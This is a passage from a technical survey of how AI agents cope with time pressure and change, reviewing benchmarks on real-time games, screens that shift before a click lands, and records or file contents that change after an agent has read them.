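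Speed isn't enough either. StartLux 27B scored highest of the 13 models Pan and colleagues tested live, with only 16.6. It takes 0.82 seconds to answer, while a smaller version that takes 0.28 seconds scored 12.2. Among models that answer in under a second, judgement seems to matter more than additional speed.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, found that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the task. They compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated share trading. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds did best in Street Fighter. A smaller model answered in 142 milliseconds but did worse, partly because the game accepts only about five actions per second, so the extra speed didn't help.

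In trading, the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, earned the most at 713 milliseconds per decision, while a 7-billion-parameter model that took 394 milliseconds lost money. Speeding up a model that picks bad trades can make it lose money faster. The simulation covered two stocks on one day and gave faster orders better prices by design. Its best daily return was 26.5%, so its returns are a poor guide to what an agent would earn in a real market.

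Delay can also change which agent has the advantage when several play together. In *ROAR* (2026), which tests agents in multiplayer shooting games, every model's average score fell under real-time conditions. According to the benchmark's analysis, a smaller model's gain relative to its rivals doesn't necessarily mean it makes better real-time decisions.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much extra reasoning helps at different speeds. It tests GPT-6 Astra at two reasoning settings on 100 small games, which the model plays from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

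| Game speed | Low reasoning effort | Extra-high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

Extra reasoning adds one win per hundred games at normal speed and 17 per hundred when the game waits for the agent. The games are also hard for people. One of the paper's authors won nine of a sample of 20 when playing them for the first time.

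### Doing the thinking in advance

If long reasoning helps only while the game is paused, one option is to do it before the game starts. Pan and colleagues use GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher that never plays live. Jev, the student, plays ten practice tasks in each game in real time. The teacher studies the failures, returns to saved positions and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed down. It then drafts instructions, watches Jev try them at full speed and revises the instructions.

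Jev keeps the new instructions only if they raise its average score on ten separate validation tasks. The final score comes from another ten tasks that are not used in the teaching.

After two rounds of coaching, Jev's live average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. The lessons included releasing the jump button before trying to jump again in Mario and not chasing food into a corridor one square wide in Snake. Jev's average with coaching was still below the 28.3 it averaged without coaching when the game was paused.

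Practice was important to the method. When the teacher wrote its instructions from the recorded failures alone, the average after one round was 13.1, slightly below Jev's starting average. With both kinds of practice, it was 19.4, although that version also used more computation.

The same instructions helped three other models, though unevenly. StartLux 4B went from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5. StartLux 27B got worse at Tetris and Temple. All these tests used the games the teacher had practised on, so they don't show that the instructions would help in a new game.

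An agent can also prepare by writing scripts. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run its own scripts, its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In one game, the model had to type a code on a keyboard whose keys kept moving. Its script found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, much faster than the model itself could have responded.

### Training a model while the game moves

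Both of those methods leave the model unchanged. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to stop thinking. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Their approach has three parts.

- The model trains in games that keep moving, so its training includes the cost of delay.
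- The software adds each new state of the game to the model's context in the middle of its reasoning, instead of after its next action.
- Training starts slowly and speeds up. At first the game moves once every 1,600 tokens, and the interval shrinks every 40 training steps until it reaches the target.

For a target of 50 tokens, the interval at training step $n$ is

$$\Delta_n = 1600\,\rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{40/640} \approx 0.81,$$

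so the game gets about a fifth less thinking time every 40 steps, over 640 steps in all.

The second part addresses the planning agent's problem in Snake, where it finished its reasoning from an old position. It applies only until the model commits to a move, so it does not cover revising a click that has already been sent.

Schneider and colleagues tested the model on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing traffic, and kept one variant of each game out of training. The table gives results for the held-out Frogger variant, in which the frog has to cross and come back. "Too slow" means the frog died while the agent was still thinking, and "wrong move" means the agent's own action killed it.

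| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Too slow | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| Game waits | 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Forced to answer in time | 400 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Forced to answer in time | 50 | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Full method | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on games that pause while it thinks never made a fatal move, but it never won at the fastest speed. It would have scored very highly on a test that paused in the same way. Forcing the model to answer within every step eliminated the deaths caused by slow answers but led to bad moves. The full method reduced both kinds of failure, though forcing answers worked slightly better at 400 tokens per step.

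These categories don't separate out failures caused by stale information. If an agent steps in front of a car because it was reasoning about an old board, the death would probably count as a wrong move, since the agent's own move killed it, even though its logic was sound.

In Snake, switching from games that wait for the agent to games that keep running made the largest difference. At 50 tokens per step, it raised the reward on familiar variants from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and speeding up gradually raised it to 0.85. On the unfamiliar variant, these last two changes together raised the reward only from 0.52 to 0.60.

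AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison, averaging 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar variants. This is compatible with the results of Wen and colleagues, who used much larger models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step, ten times the maximum in these tests by Schneider and colleagues. Forced answers did better here than with R1, going from useless to second best, probably because this model learned to work within the limit during training.

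### How much carries over to office and web work

The sizes of these effects shouldn't carry over to other settings. Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose speeds at which thinking and acting compete. The default action in a game also often does damage, such as when a snake keeps heading for the wall because the agent hasn't sent an instruction. A spreadsheet usually stays unchanged while the agent thinks.

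Slow answers can still cause trouble in office work. Suppose an agent takes 14 seconds per response, as GPT-6.1-sol did in Snake, and receives one relevant email every ten minutes. The chance that an email arrives during any one response is only about 2%, so the agent would rarely be too slow for a single decision. But a task that needs 50 responses takes nearly 12 minutes. An email will probably arrive in that time, so the agent would often finish the task with outdated information.

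For that reason, the Snake plan that started from an outdated position seems more relevant to office work than GPT-6.1-sol's near-zero scores. The remedy is to check the current state before carrying out a plan, which also takes little effort in an office task.

The other remedies are harder to use outside games. Pan and colleagues' teacher needs saved positions that it can replay, which are available in a test copy of a website but not in a live bank account. AgileThinker needs to read the planner's unfinished reasoning, which Wen and colleagues could not get from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Schneider and colleagues' gradual speed-up needs control over how fast the environment changes, and they tested it on one small model in two simple games. Scripts look the most practical for office software, where an agent can often tell in advance what it will be waiting for.

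Teaching an agent to think less on every task would be a mistake. Aggarwal and Welleck also made a version of each of their games that doesn't require real-time play. In those versions, the higher reasoning setting raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 58% to 66%. Most office tasks are closer to those versions, so an agent that had learned from live games to answer quickly would be less accurate on them without benefiting from the speed.

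## Screens that change before the click lands

The planning agent in Snake crashed because it followed its plan without checking where the snake had moved. Chen and Wang study the same mistake with buttons, login codes and other ordinary interface elements. In their benchmark, ChronotopeGym, an agent that always hit a balloon on a paused screen never hit one that drifted at 8 pixels per second, although its clicks met the deadline. When the software updated the click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, the agent hit the balloon every time, without responding any faster.

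### Five tasks

Each ChronotopeGym task changes one thing while the agent is thinking.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears |
| Moving Balloon | Click a balloon | The balloon's position |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type the four-digit code shown on the screen | The code |
| Displaced Button | Click "Continue" on a form | A banner appears and pushes the button down |
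| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait, according to a fixed rule | The signal, and with it the right action |

An agent's action has to match the state of the screen when the application receives it. In one authenticator run, the code changes from 5858 to 2860 while the agent is thinking, and the agent fails because it types 5858.

Some control versions delay the change until 14 seconds, by which time the agent has normally responded. If an agent fails one of these, it probably misread the code or misplaced the click. Every agent also had to pass a paused version of a task before Chen and Wang tested its timing, so ordinary mistakes shouldn't affect the timed scores much.

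### Paused, Replay and Live

Chen and Wang run the tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task does not change while the agent thinks. In Live, the task keeps changing and the original answer can stop working. In Replay, the agent gets the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but the application still accepts the original answer. An agent that types 5858 after the code has changed to 2860 passes in Replay and fails in Live.

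A drop from Paused to Replay would mean the changing images themselves confuse the agent. The agent sees the same things in Replay and Live, so a drop from Replay to Live has to come from its answers going out of date.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that can read screenshots, passed all 100 trials of the notification task in Paused and in Replay, and failed all 100 in Live. It identified the right button but acted too late, taking 5.3 seconds when the notification closed after 4.

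The agent's scores on Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal also fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, but its Live responses on these tasks arrived before the deadline, so a faster deadline check would not have flagged either action. By the time the responses arrived, the balloon had moved, and the trading signal had reversed two seconds into the agent's response.

The drop isn't always total. An agent that uses one model to plan and another to find things on the screen fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live.

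### How far the balloon moves

If the balloon moves at speed $v$ and the click arrives a time $L$ after the screenshot, the click lands behind the balloon by

$$d = vL.$$

If $L$ is 5.3 seconds, as in the notification task, the balloon moves about 11 pixels at a speed of 2 pixels per second, 21 at 4, 42 at 8 and 85 at 16. In a run that Chen and Wang illustrate, the click misses by 84 pixels, which fits a speed of 16 pixels per second and a delay of 5.25 seconds.

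The agent hit the balloon in every trial at 2 pixels per second and missed in every trial at 4. On these assumptions, a click can be off by 11 pixels and still hit, but not by 21. The score drops straight from 100% to 0% because the model takes about the same time in each trial, so at a given speed the balloon always moves about the same distance before the click. With more variable response times, the score would fall more gradually.

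Halving the delay would let the agent hit a balloon that moves twice as fast, but not one faster still. Chen and Wang separated the age of the information from the speed of the response by changing only the screenshot that supplied the coordinates. They kept the model call, the moment of commitment and the moment the click arrived fixed. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks always missed with coordinates from the first screenshot and always hit with coordinates from the latest one. Stale information must therefore have caused the misses.

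### Keep, restart or update

When the screen changes while the agent is thinking, the harness can keep the original action, restart the model on a newer screenshot, or update only the outdated part of the action. Chen and Wang compared these three options using Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives successes out of 100, and a dash means they didn't report a result.

| What changes | Keep | Restart | Update |
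|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | – | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

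Restarting works when the screen changes once and then stays the same, because the second answer is still right when it arrives. If the screen keeps changing, the new answer starts going out of date as soon as the model begins working on it, so restarting can't catch up.

The row for 2 pixels per second is the odd one. The original click would have hit, but restarting the model made every trial fail. Chen and Wang blame the extra delay, and restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds to the response. But the restarted model aims at a newer position, so only the time since the newer screenshot should matter. In 6.1 seconds the balloon moves about 12 pixels, hardly more than the 11 pixels by which the original click could be off and still hit. Either the limit lies between those two distances or the newer screenshot was already old when the second call began. The harness restarts the model once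 the balloon has moved 6 pixels, which takes 3 seconds at this speed. If the second call had to wait for the first to finish, its screenshot would be more than 8 seconds old when the click arrived, and the click would land about 17 pixels off.

At 1 pixel per second, the balloon moves only about 5 pixels before the click, which is too little to trigger a restart. The score of 100 for restarting at that speed therefore probably doesn't measure the effect of restarts.

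Updating is much faster, taking a median of 1.2 milliseconds, because the software only has to find the balloon again or reread the code. It also raised the score of a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 0 to 69 hits out of 100 on a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second.

Updating the click position doesn't change the chosen action, so it can't help when the trading signal reverses. If the signal changes to "sell" after the agent has decided to click "buy", the software can find the "buy" button's current position, but the click will still place the wrong order. The agent has to decide again. That should work if the new signal lasts through another model call, as the new code did, but Chen and Wang's comparison doesn't include the trading task.

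The bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the update rule for each task. The rule for the balloon has to identify the balloon as the relevant object and specify how to find it. Chen and Wang suggest that another model could work out which parts of a pending action to refresh, but calling that model would take time that the update was supposed to save.

They also ran the models locally on a single NVIDIA GB10 GPU, so the response times are specific to that machine. Because they designed all five tasks to make a pending action go wrong, the scores don't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

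### Answering in time

Up-to-date coordinates don't help if the button has already disappeared, so Chen and Wang also tried to make the whole response faster. Their controller, Chronotope, decides whether to keep, update or reconsider a pending action, and asks the model for only a short command. They compared it with Agent S3, an open-source agent that writes out checks, analysis and plans before it acts. Both used Qwen3.8-27B.

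With 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of trials and Agent S3 in 88%. With 8 seconds, Chronotope still succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. Neither succeeded in any trial with 1 second.

Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% lower. Most of that, 61.4 percentage points, came from generating less text. Finding the target without separate model calls saved another 16.2 points, and shorter inputs saved 7.1. Keeping the controller's own work on the GPU, which the paper presents as central to the design, cut response time by only 2.4% in a separate comparison. An ordinary agent could therefore get much of the benefit by writing less before each click, at least on tasks as simple as these. These tasks are a weak test of whether Agent S3's written analysis is worthwhile on harder ones.

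An agent can also do some of the work before anything happens. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested this with a prompt that appears briefly and asks for one of three keys. The agent knows that a prompt is coming but not which key it will ask for.

While the screen isn't changing, the model writes a list of responses, such as "if the prompt is for this key, press it". When the prompt appears, the same model only has to pick the matching entry, which takes about 325 milliseconds, compared with 567 for a full response.

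Preparing the list raised success from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials with a 650-millisecond window, and from 0 to 28 with a 500-millisecond window. The agent never pressed a wrong key, partly because the software discards any choice that comes too late or matches nothing on the list.

Two other ways of acting early scored zero. One prepared a fixed sequence of key presses, which can't work without knowing the key. The other predicted two steps ahead but called the model again after each observation, so it still had to generate a full response after the prompt appeared.

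The list also has to last until the model could produce another one. If $L_{95}$ is the response time that the model stays under 95% of the time, and $M$ is a safety margin, Dong and colleagues require the list to cover

$$T_{\text{cover}} \ge L_{95} + M.$$

With a half-second margin, this came to about 2.4 seconds, and the benefit appeared when the agent had roughly that long to prepare.

In this test the agent could list every possible response, which it can seldom do on a web page. On an existing set of dynamic browser tasks, the method only matched an agent that reacts to each screenshot. The method looks better suited to a trading signal that can only mean buy, sell or wait, a case that updating coordinates can't fix.

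### Seeing what happens between screenshots

In the failures described so far, the agent or its software had the information it needed but didn't use it in time. An agent that takes one screenshot every few seconds also misses some events altogether. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks in ten groups, including recorded podcasts, meetings, phone calls, rotating carousels, live dashboards, brief notifications and games. In one task, the agent has to count how many of five customer reviews contain the word "excellent", but the page shows one review at a time and changes it every few seconds.

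Li and Shi's remedy, the Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), checks the screen about three times a second between the agent's steps. It gives the agent up to five images in which something has changed and a transcript of any speech. At each step, the model also writes a short note about what is new, which stays in its context after the images are removed.

AOI also changes the format of the model's input, mainly by adding a text list of the buttons, fields and links on the page. To separate the effect of the new format from that of the extra images and sound, Li and Shi ran the format without them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

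| Model | One screenshot per step | New format only | Full AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 57 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 46 | 69 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 34 | 55 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 21 | 34 |

The format accounted for 19 of Claude's 44 extra points. It also helped on a control set of 50 silent pages that never change by themselves. Claude went from solving 43 of those tasks to solving all 50, even though AOI captured only seven extra images across the set.

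Much of the remaining gain has more to do with hearing than with timing. Of the 44 additional tasks that Claude solved, 25 involved podcasts, meetings or phone calls. Without sound, it had solved only 3 of the 30 tasks in those groups. But Claude also improved from 4 to 9 out of 10 on tasks with brief notifications, which directly test whether it misses events.

On their own, with the format held fixed, the images added only one point to Claude's score, and it made no difference whether Li and Shi picked them at random, at regular intervals or by how much had changed. The images added ten points when Claude also wrote notes. They lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points: it rose from 36% to 57% with the images off but only to 45% with them on, and the smaller gain could be chance.

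Watching more closely tells the agent more about the game but also delays its reactions. With Claude, AOI spent about 2.5 seconds per step on observation, compared with 0.2 seconds for the ordinary loop. Claude's score on the games fell from 5 out of 10 to 2, and none of the five models in the table did better on games with AOI.

Each score in the table comes from a single run of the 100 tasks. Claude with AOI scored 82%, 78% and 76% in three runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Most of the gains are far larger. AOI can still miss anything that lasts less than about 300 milliseconds, and all the speech in the tasks is synthetic.

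### Looking too early

Agents usually wait for a fixed time after each action before taking the next screenshot. If the wait is too short, the agent takes the screenshot before the interface has finished responding, for example while a page is still loading. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a premature observation. The agent's own action causes the change that the screenshot misses.

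They also measure stale actions. Let $v(a, s)$ be 1 if action $a$ is valid on screen $s$ and 0 if it isn't. An action is stale if

$$v(a, s_{\text{seen}}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v(a, s_{\text{sent}}) = 0,$$

where $s_{\text{seen}}$ is the screenshot the agent used and $s_{\text{sent}}$ is the screen at the moment it sends the action. This is broader than "stale" in ChronotopeGym, where the harness must also have received newer evidence before the agent committed.

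Su and colleagues use an even broader measure of staleness, because a log of screen images doesn't show whether an action was valid. They count an action as stale if any part of the screen changed significantly between the screenshot and the action. If a new message appears in one corner during that time, a click in the opposite corner counts as stale.

The proposed remedy, NightWatch, adds a small model of 0.8 billion parameters that watches the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still there. Depending on the answers, the software can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel a pending action, or stop waiting once the screen has settled.

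Su and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, which uses real desktop applications, and on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound. They ran each task three times. The table gives the results with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash model.

| Measure | Fixed wait | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: tasks solved | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| OSWorld: steps with a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% |
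| OSWorld: steps with a stale action (broad measure) | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld: time per task outside model calls | 197 s | 133 s |
| OSWorld: total time per task | 666 s | 615 s |
| DynaCU-Bench: tasks solved | 39.5% | 44.2% |

On OSWorld, NightWatch saved time but did not clearly change the number of tasks solved, since scores varied by about four points between runs. Most of the time saved came from ending waits early. Half the screens settled within 1.2 seconds of an action, but one in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds, so any fixed wait is too long for most steps and too short for some.

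Two results weaken the evidence from NightWatch's 4.7-point gain on DynaCU-Bench. NightWatch and the fixed wait both scored 34.7% when the agent was the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. And when Su and colleagues rebuilt the fixed wait inside their own software and ran it again with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, it scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%, a 6.2-point difference between two versions of the same baseline.

The evidence that cancelling out-of-date clicks works as intended is stronger. When Su and colleagues switched off only that part of NightWatch, the share of actions whose target had changed before the agent sent them rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. In a whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the centre hole and took almost five seconds to produce a click. The mole had moved by then, so NightWatch cancelled the click and showed the agent the new screen, and the agent hit the mole in its new position. The agent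 won this game in all three runs with NightWatch and in none with the fixed wait.

Cancelling a click means asking the model again, so NightWatch has the same weakness as restarting in ChronotopeGym. It worked on the mole because the mole stayed in the new hole long enough for the model to answer again. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed every run with or without NightWatch. It took an average of 9.1 seconds to generate each step on those tasks, and most of its runs with NightWatch hit the time limit. Su and colleagues conclude that their method suits screens that change more slowly than the agent reasons.

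They also tested AOI on the same web tasks, after removing its list of page elements so that every method worked from screenshots alone. It scored 37.4%, slightly below the fixed wait. They used a different model from Li and Shi, but the result fits the finding that AOI's extra images do little without its other components.

### How often it happens in ordinary software

Su and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a change only if it affects the small area around the agent's target. With the fixed wait on OSWorld, such changes affected 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular point. In ordinary desktop work, targets seem to rarely move or disappear before the click unless an attacker is deliberately changing the page. But OSWorld is mostly static, and a desktop with incoming calls and chat messages would probably give a higher figure.

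Premature observations were more common there, and they also occur in software that people use. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents that operate graphical interfaces. They class 18.2% of these as synchronization failures, but most of those involve problems such as crashed sessions that the agent keeps trying to use. The closest pattern to a premature observation, in which a tool reports success or captures the page before the interface has settled, appeared in 8 of the 40 agents and made up about 3% of all 335 failures.

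Those numbers are counts of defects in programs, so they don't measure how often a user would run into one. The total is also a poor guide to what users report, because Shao and colleagues searched all 40 agents for each defect they had confirmed in one.

One of the eight agents, cua, reports a key press as successful before the operating system has finished drawing the result. The next screenshot can still show the old screen. An agent that concludes the key press failed may press the key again, which could do real damage if the key submits a payment.

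## Facts that change after the agent has read them

The moving balloon and the changing login code were on the screen, so software could correct the agent's action by checking the screen again. But many of the facts an agent relies on come from a page it left several steps earlier. If the record behind that page changes, the current screen may look normal. The agent then finds out only if it goes back to check or if something shows it the new value.

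*EnvOS*, the benchmark in which a later request changes a clinic record, tests whether agents catch such changes. OSWorld 2.0 (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on realistic computer workflows, also updates information during a task. *EnvOS* is distinctive because it keeps evidence that each agent received the old value before the change.

### A clinic that moves during the booking

The agent works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a booking portal. It has to book an appointment that fits the calendar, at the clinic where a particular session takes place. A run goes like this:

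1. The agent opens the portal's sessions page and reads the session's location.
2. It opens the booking form, and the session's location in the database changes without notice.
3. It fills in the form, reaches the confirmation step and confirms.
4. The grader compares the booked clinic with the session's location in the database at the moment of booking.

The agent can reopen the sessions page at any time before it confirms, and the page will show the new location. It has 48 actions for the whole task.

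The location has to change after the agent has received the old one. Otherwise the agent would read the new location the first time, and a correct booking would not show that it had checked again. The software therefore waits until the portal has sent the sessions page, then changes the location once, on the next booking request. It records what reached the model as well as what the portal sent, because a page can leave the portal without arriving. Neither record can show whether the model understood what it read.

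Before testing any model, the developers ran scripts on the generated tasks. A reference script had to complete each task correctly after the change, to prove that the task was solvable. Deliberately careless scripts had to fail, since a task they could pass wouldn't distinguish agents that use the current location from those that use the old one. The developers also gave the grader good records, damaged records and near misses to see whether it could tell them apart. They excluded a task from the experiment if any check couldn't run.

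After each run, the software checks whether the run was valid, then whether the agent succeeded. If the model provider's service fails during a run, that run doesn't count against the agent, and the developers can replace it from a limited reserve. If the agent uses up its actions, the run counts as a failure.

### A reminder against the value itself

The developers gave Claude Opus 5 the same 16 bookings with three versions of the confirmation step. The first adds nothing. The second adds a reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record. The third adds both of these and the current location.

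Without extra information, Opus 5 booked the old location in all 16 runs. With the reminder, it booked the old location in 14 of 16 runs and succeeded in the other 2. It followed the link in only one run. With the location on display, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and never completed a booking in the other.

The reminder may still help a little, but a difference of two bookings is too small to tell. The experiment can't separate several possible explanations for the much larger effect of displaying the new location. The location may have stood out because it contradicted what the agent remembered, or because it was prominent. Displaying it also meant the agent didn't have to reread the record. Running out of actions doesn't explain the failures with the reminder, since the agent completed a booking in all 14 failed runs.

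The 15 successes are evidence that Opus 5 can use a correction once it sees one, but not much evidence about whether it would look for one, because the third version doesn't require it to look.

### An insurance limit that changes before approval

In the second task, the agent approves an insurance claim for the amount

$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit}).$$

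The policy's limit changes after the agent has read it, when the agent opens the approval form. In one claim, the limit rises from 1,550 to 3,050. The correct amount to approve is 2,694.51, which is the amount claimed minus the deductible and is below the new limit. An agent that uses the old limit approves 1,550, and one that copies the new limit without doing the calculation approves 3,050.

In half the runs, the review step shows the current policy again, but not the amount to approve. The table gives successes for both tasks.

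| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Without the extra display, Opus 5 went back to the policy page after the change in all ten runs. Sonnet 5 went back in one, and that was the only run it got right.

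Sonnet 5's one failure in the last column, with the policy on display, was a formatting error. It approved the correct amount but put other text before the required result line. In all five of its failures, Gemini used up its 40 actions without approving anything. Without the display, it had approved an outdated amount in nine of ten runs, so the display seems to have stopped it from using the old limit, but Gemini still didn't always finish the task. Gemini also received its screenshots differently from the Claude models, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

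Without extra help, Opus 5 caught every change in the insurance task and none in the clinic task. The wording of the instructions is a likely reason. The insurance instructions call for the limit "as it stands when you approve" and include a warning that an approval can't be changed. The clinic instructions don't refer to the moment of booking like this. But Sonnet 5 and Gemini mostly failed with the same insurance instructions, so the wording isn't enough for every model. Running the clinic task with a similar sentence added would test this explanation.

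### Which differences survive correction

Each booking or claim appears under every version, so the developers compared the versions case by case. In the clinic task, 13 bookings succeeded only when the location was on display, none succeeded only with the reminder, and three came out the same way under both. If the display made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to fall either way, and the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be

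$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.00024.$$

Running many tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so the developers also applied a standard correction, the Holm method, to 12 tests. The clinic result remains clearly significant, at $p = 0.0029$.

Sonnet 5's improvement is not significant at the usual 0.05 level after correction. Eight claims succeeded only when the policy was displayed, and none succeeded only when it wasn't, which gives $p = 0.0078$ before correction and 0.078 after. Gemini's improvement is not significant even before correction, at $p = 0.0625$.

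The correction may be too strict for Sonnet 5. The developers settled the list of 12 after seeing the insurance results, and it includes planned GPT-6 experiments that never ran. Sonnet 5's result did pass the test the developers had chosen in advance. In an earlier, exploratory version of the clinic experiment, displaying the current location also raised Sonnet 5's score, from 0 to 6 out of 10. The effect is probably real, though ten claims are too few to measure its size precisely.

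### Can the grader be trusted?

Defects in a benchmark's own software can look like agent failures. During development, the team found 11 defects in its software, seven of which had already affected the code behind recorded verdicts. It therefore tested the grading by deliberately corrupting the records of finished runs, for example by editing a record so that the clinic moved before the agent had seen its old location.

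In one test, GPT-6 used the written rules and a description of the record format to design damage to the records, without seeing the software. The developers then made the edits. The grading system caught 24 of the 26 damaged records, gave no verdict on the other two, and accepted all 10 undamaged records.

In a second test, the developers had less control over the cases. A Gemini agent designed them and wrote the program that created them, and the developers ran that program without reading it. This time the system caught 25 of 39 damaged records, accepted 12 as clean and gave no verdict on 2. It also rejected 3 of 16 records that should have passed. Simple programs that checked the raw logs caught only 4 of the 39 damaged records.

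The developers dispute 19 of the 56 verdicts that the Gemini agent expected, and some of their complaints are clearly fair. For example, one supposedly damaged record was identical to the original. Excluding the disputed cases, the system caught 25 of 29 and accepted two, one of which contained an unwanted change to somebody else's appointment.

The second test better shows what the grader would miss, because the people who built the grader weren't involved in creating the cases. It casts little doubt on the main results, since the damage was deliberate. Separate code from the same team also gave the same results as the grader on every counted run in the completed experiments, except for one calendar condition that it couldn't check.

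### Old file contents in the agent's context

An agent's context is the text that the model receives each time the harness calls it, including earlier tool results. Those results stay in the context even after their source has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a shop's software. The agent reads a file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100, and somebody then lowers the minimum to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers "no" because its context still contains the old minimum.

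One set of 40 tasks draws on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each task begins with a false sentence in one or more files, such as one with a wrong date or name. As soon as the agent reads that sentence, the software restores the original. The files then contain the correct answer, but the agent's context still holds the false sentence.

The experiment compares four ways of handling the change. The harness can do nothing, or add an alert that a file has been modified. It can also provide a tool that shows the old and new text side by side, and reject any answer until the agent has used it. The fourth is the paper's own system, Concord, which repairs the context directly. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40.

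| Model | No signal | Alert | Old and new text | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when nothing changed, so the questions weren't too hard. The scores in the "no signal" column may be slightly too high, however, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and a model that already knows a fact can answer correctly despite the false sentence in its context.

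As with the reminder in the clinic task, alerts in the GLM 5.2 runs helped mainly when they led the agent to check again. The agent was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

GLM 5.2 still got nine answers wrong even when it had to view the old and new text before answering. The false sentence was still in its context from the first reading and may have continued to influence the answer. Sonnet 5 also used more tokens with this method, about 1.08 million on the 40 tasks, compared with 0.59 million when it got no signal and 0.50 million with Concord.

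Concord records which file and which lines each tool result came from. When the file changes, Concord checks whether the change affects those lines, so the model never has to decide whether to re-check them. If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context; otherwise, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again.

The perfect scores come from conditions that suit this method. Liu and colleagues changed individual facts in local files, and the prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it could miss a change made by another program. Concord also doesn't correct conclusions that the agent has already drawn. If the shop agent has written in its plan that shipping is charged on orders of 60, that line stays the same when Concord changes 100 to 50 in the context. Agents often write plans and summaries, so this gap could matter a good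 deal in longer tasks.

### Knowing when to look again

Concord can help only when software can detect the change. Agents often can't detect a change in a flight price or a hotel's availability, so they have to judge from the time that has passed whether their information is still current. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already called a tool and the user then asks a related question.

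The agent can make two opposite errors. It can rely on an old result that has probably changed, such as a share price from an hour ago. Or it can waste time and money repeating a call for something that hasn't changed, such as the radius of the Earth. An agent that never repeats a call avoids the second error but often makes the first.

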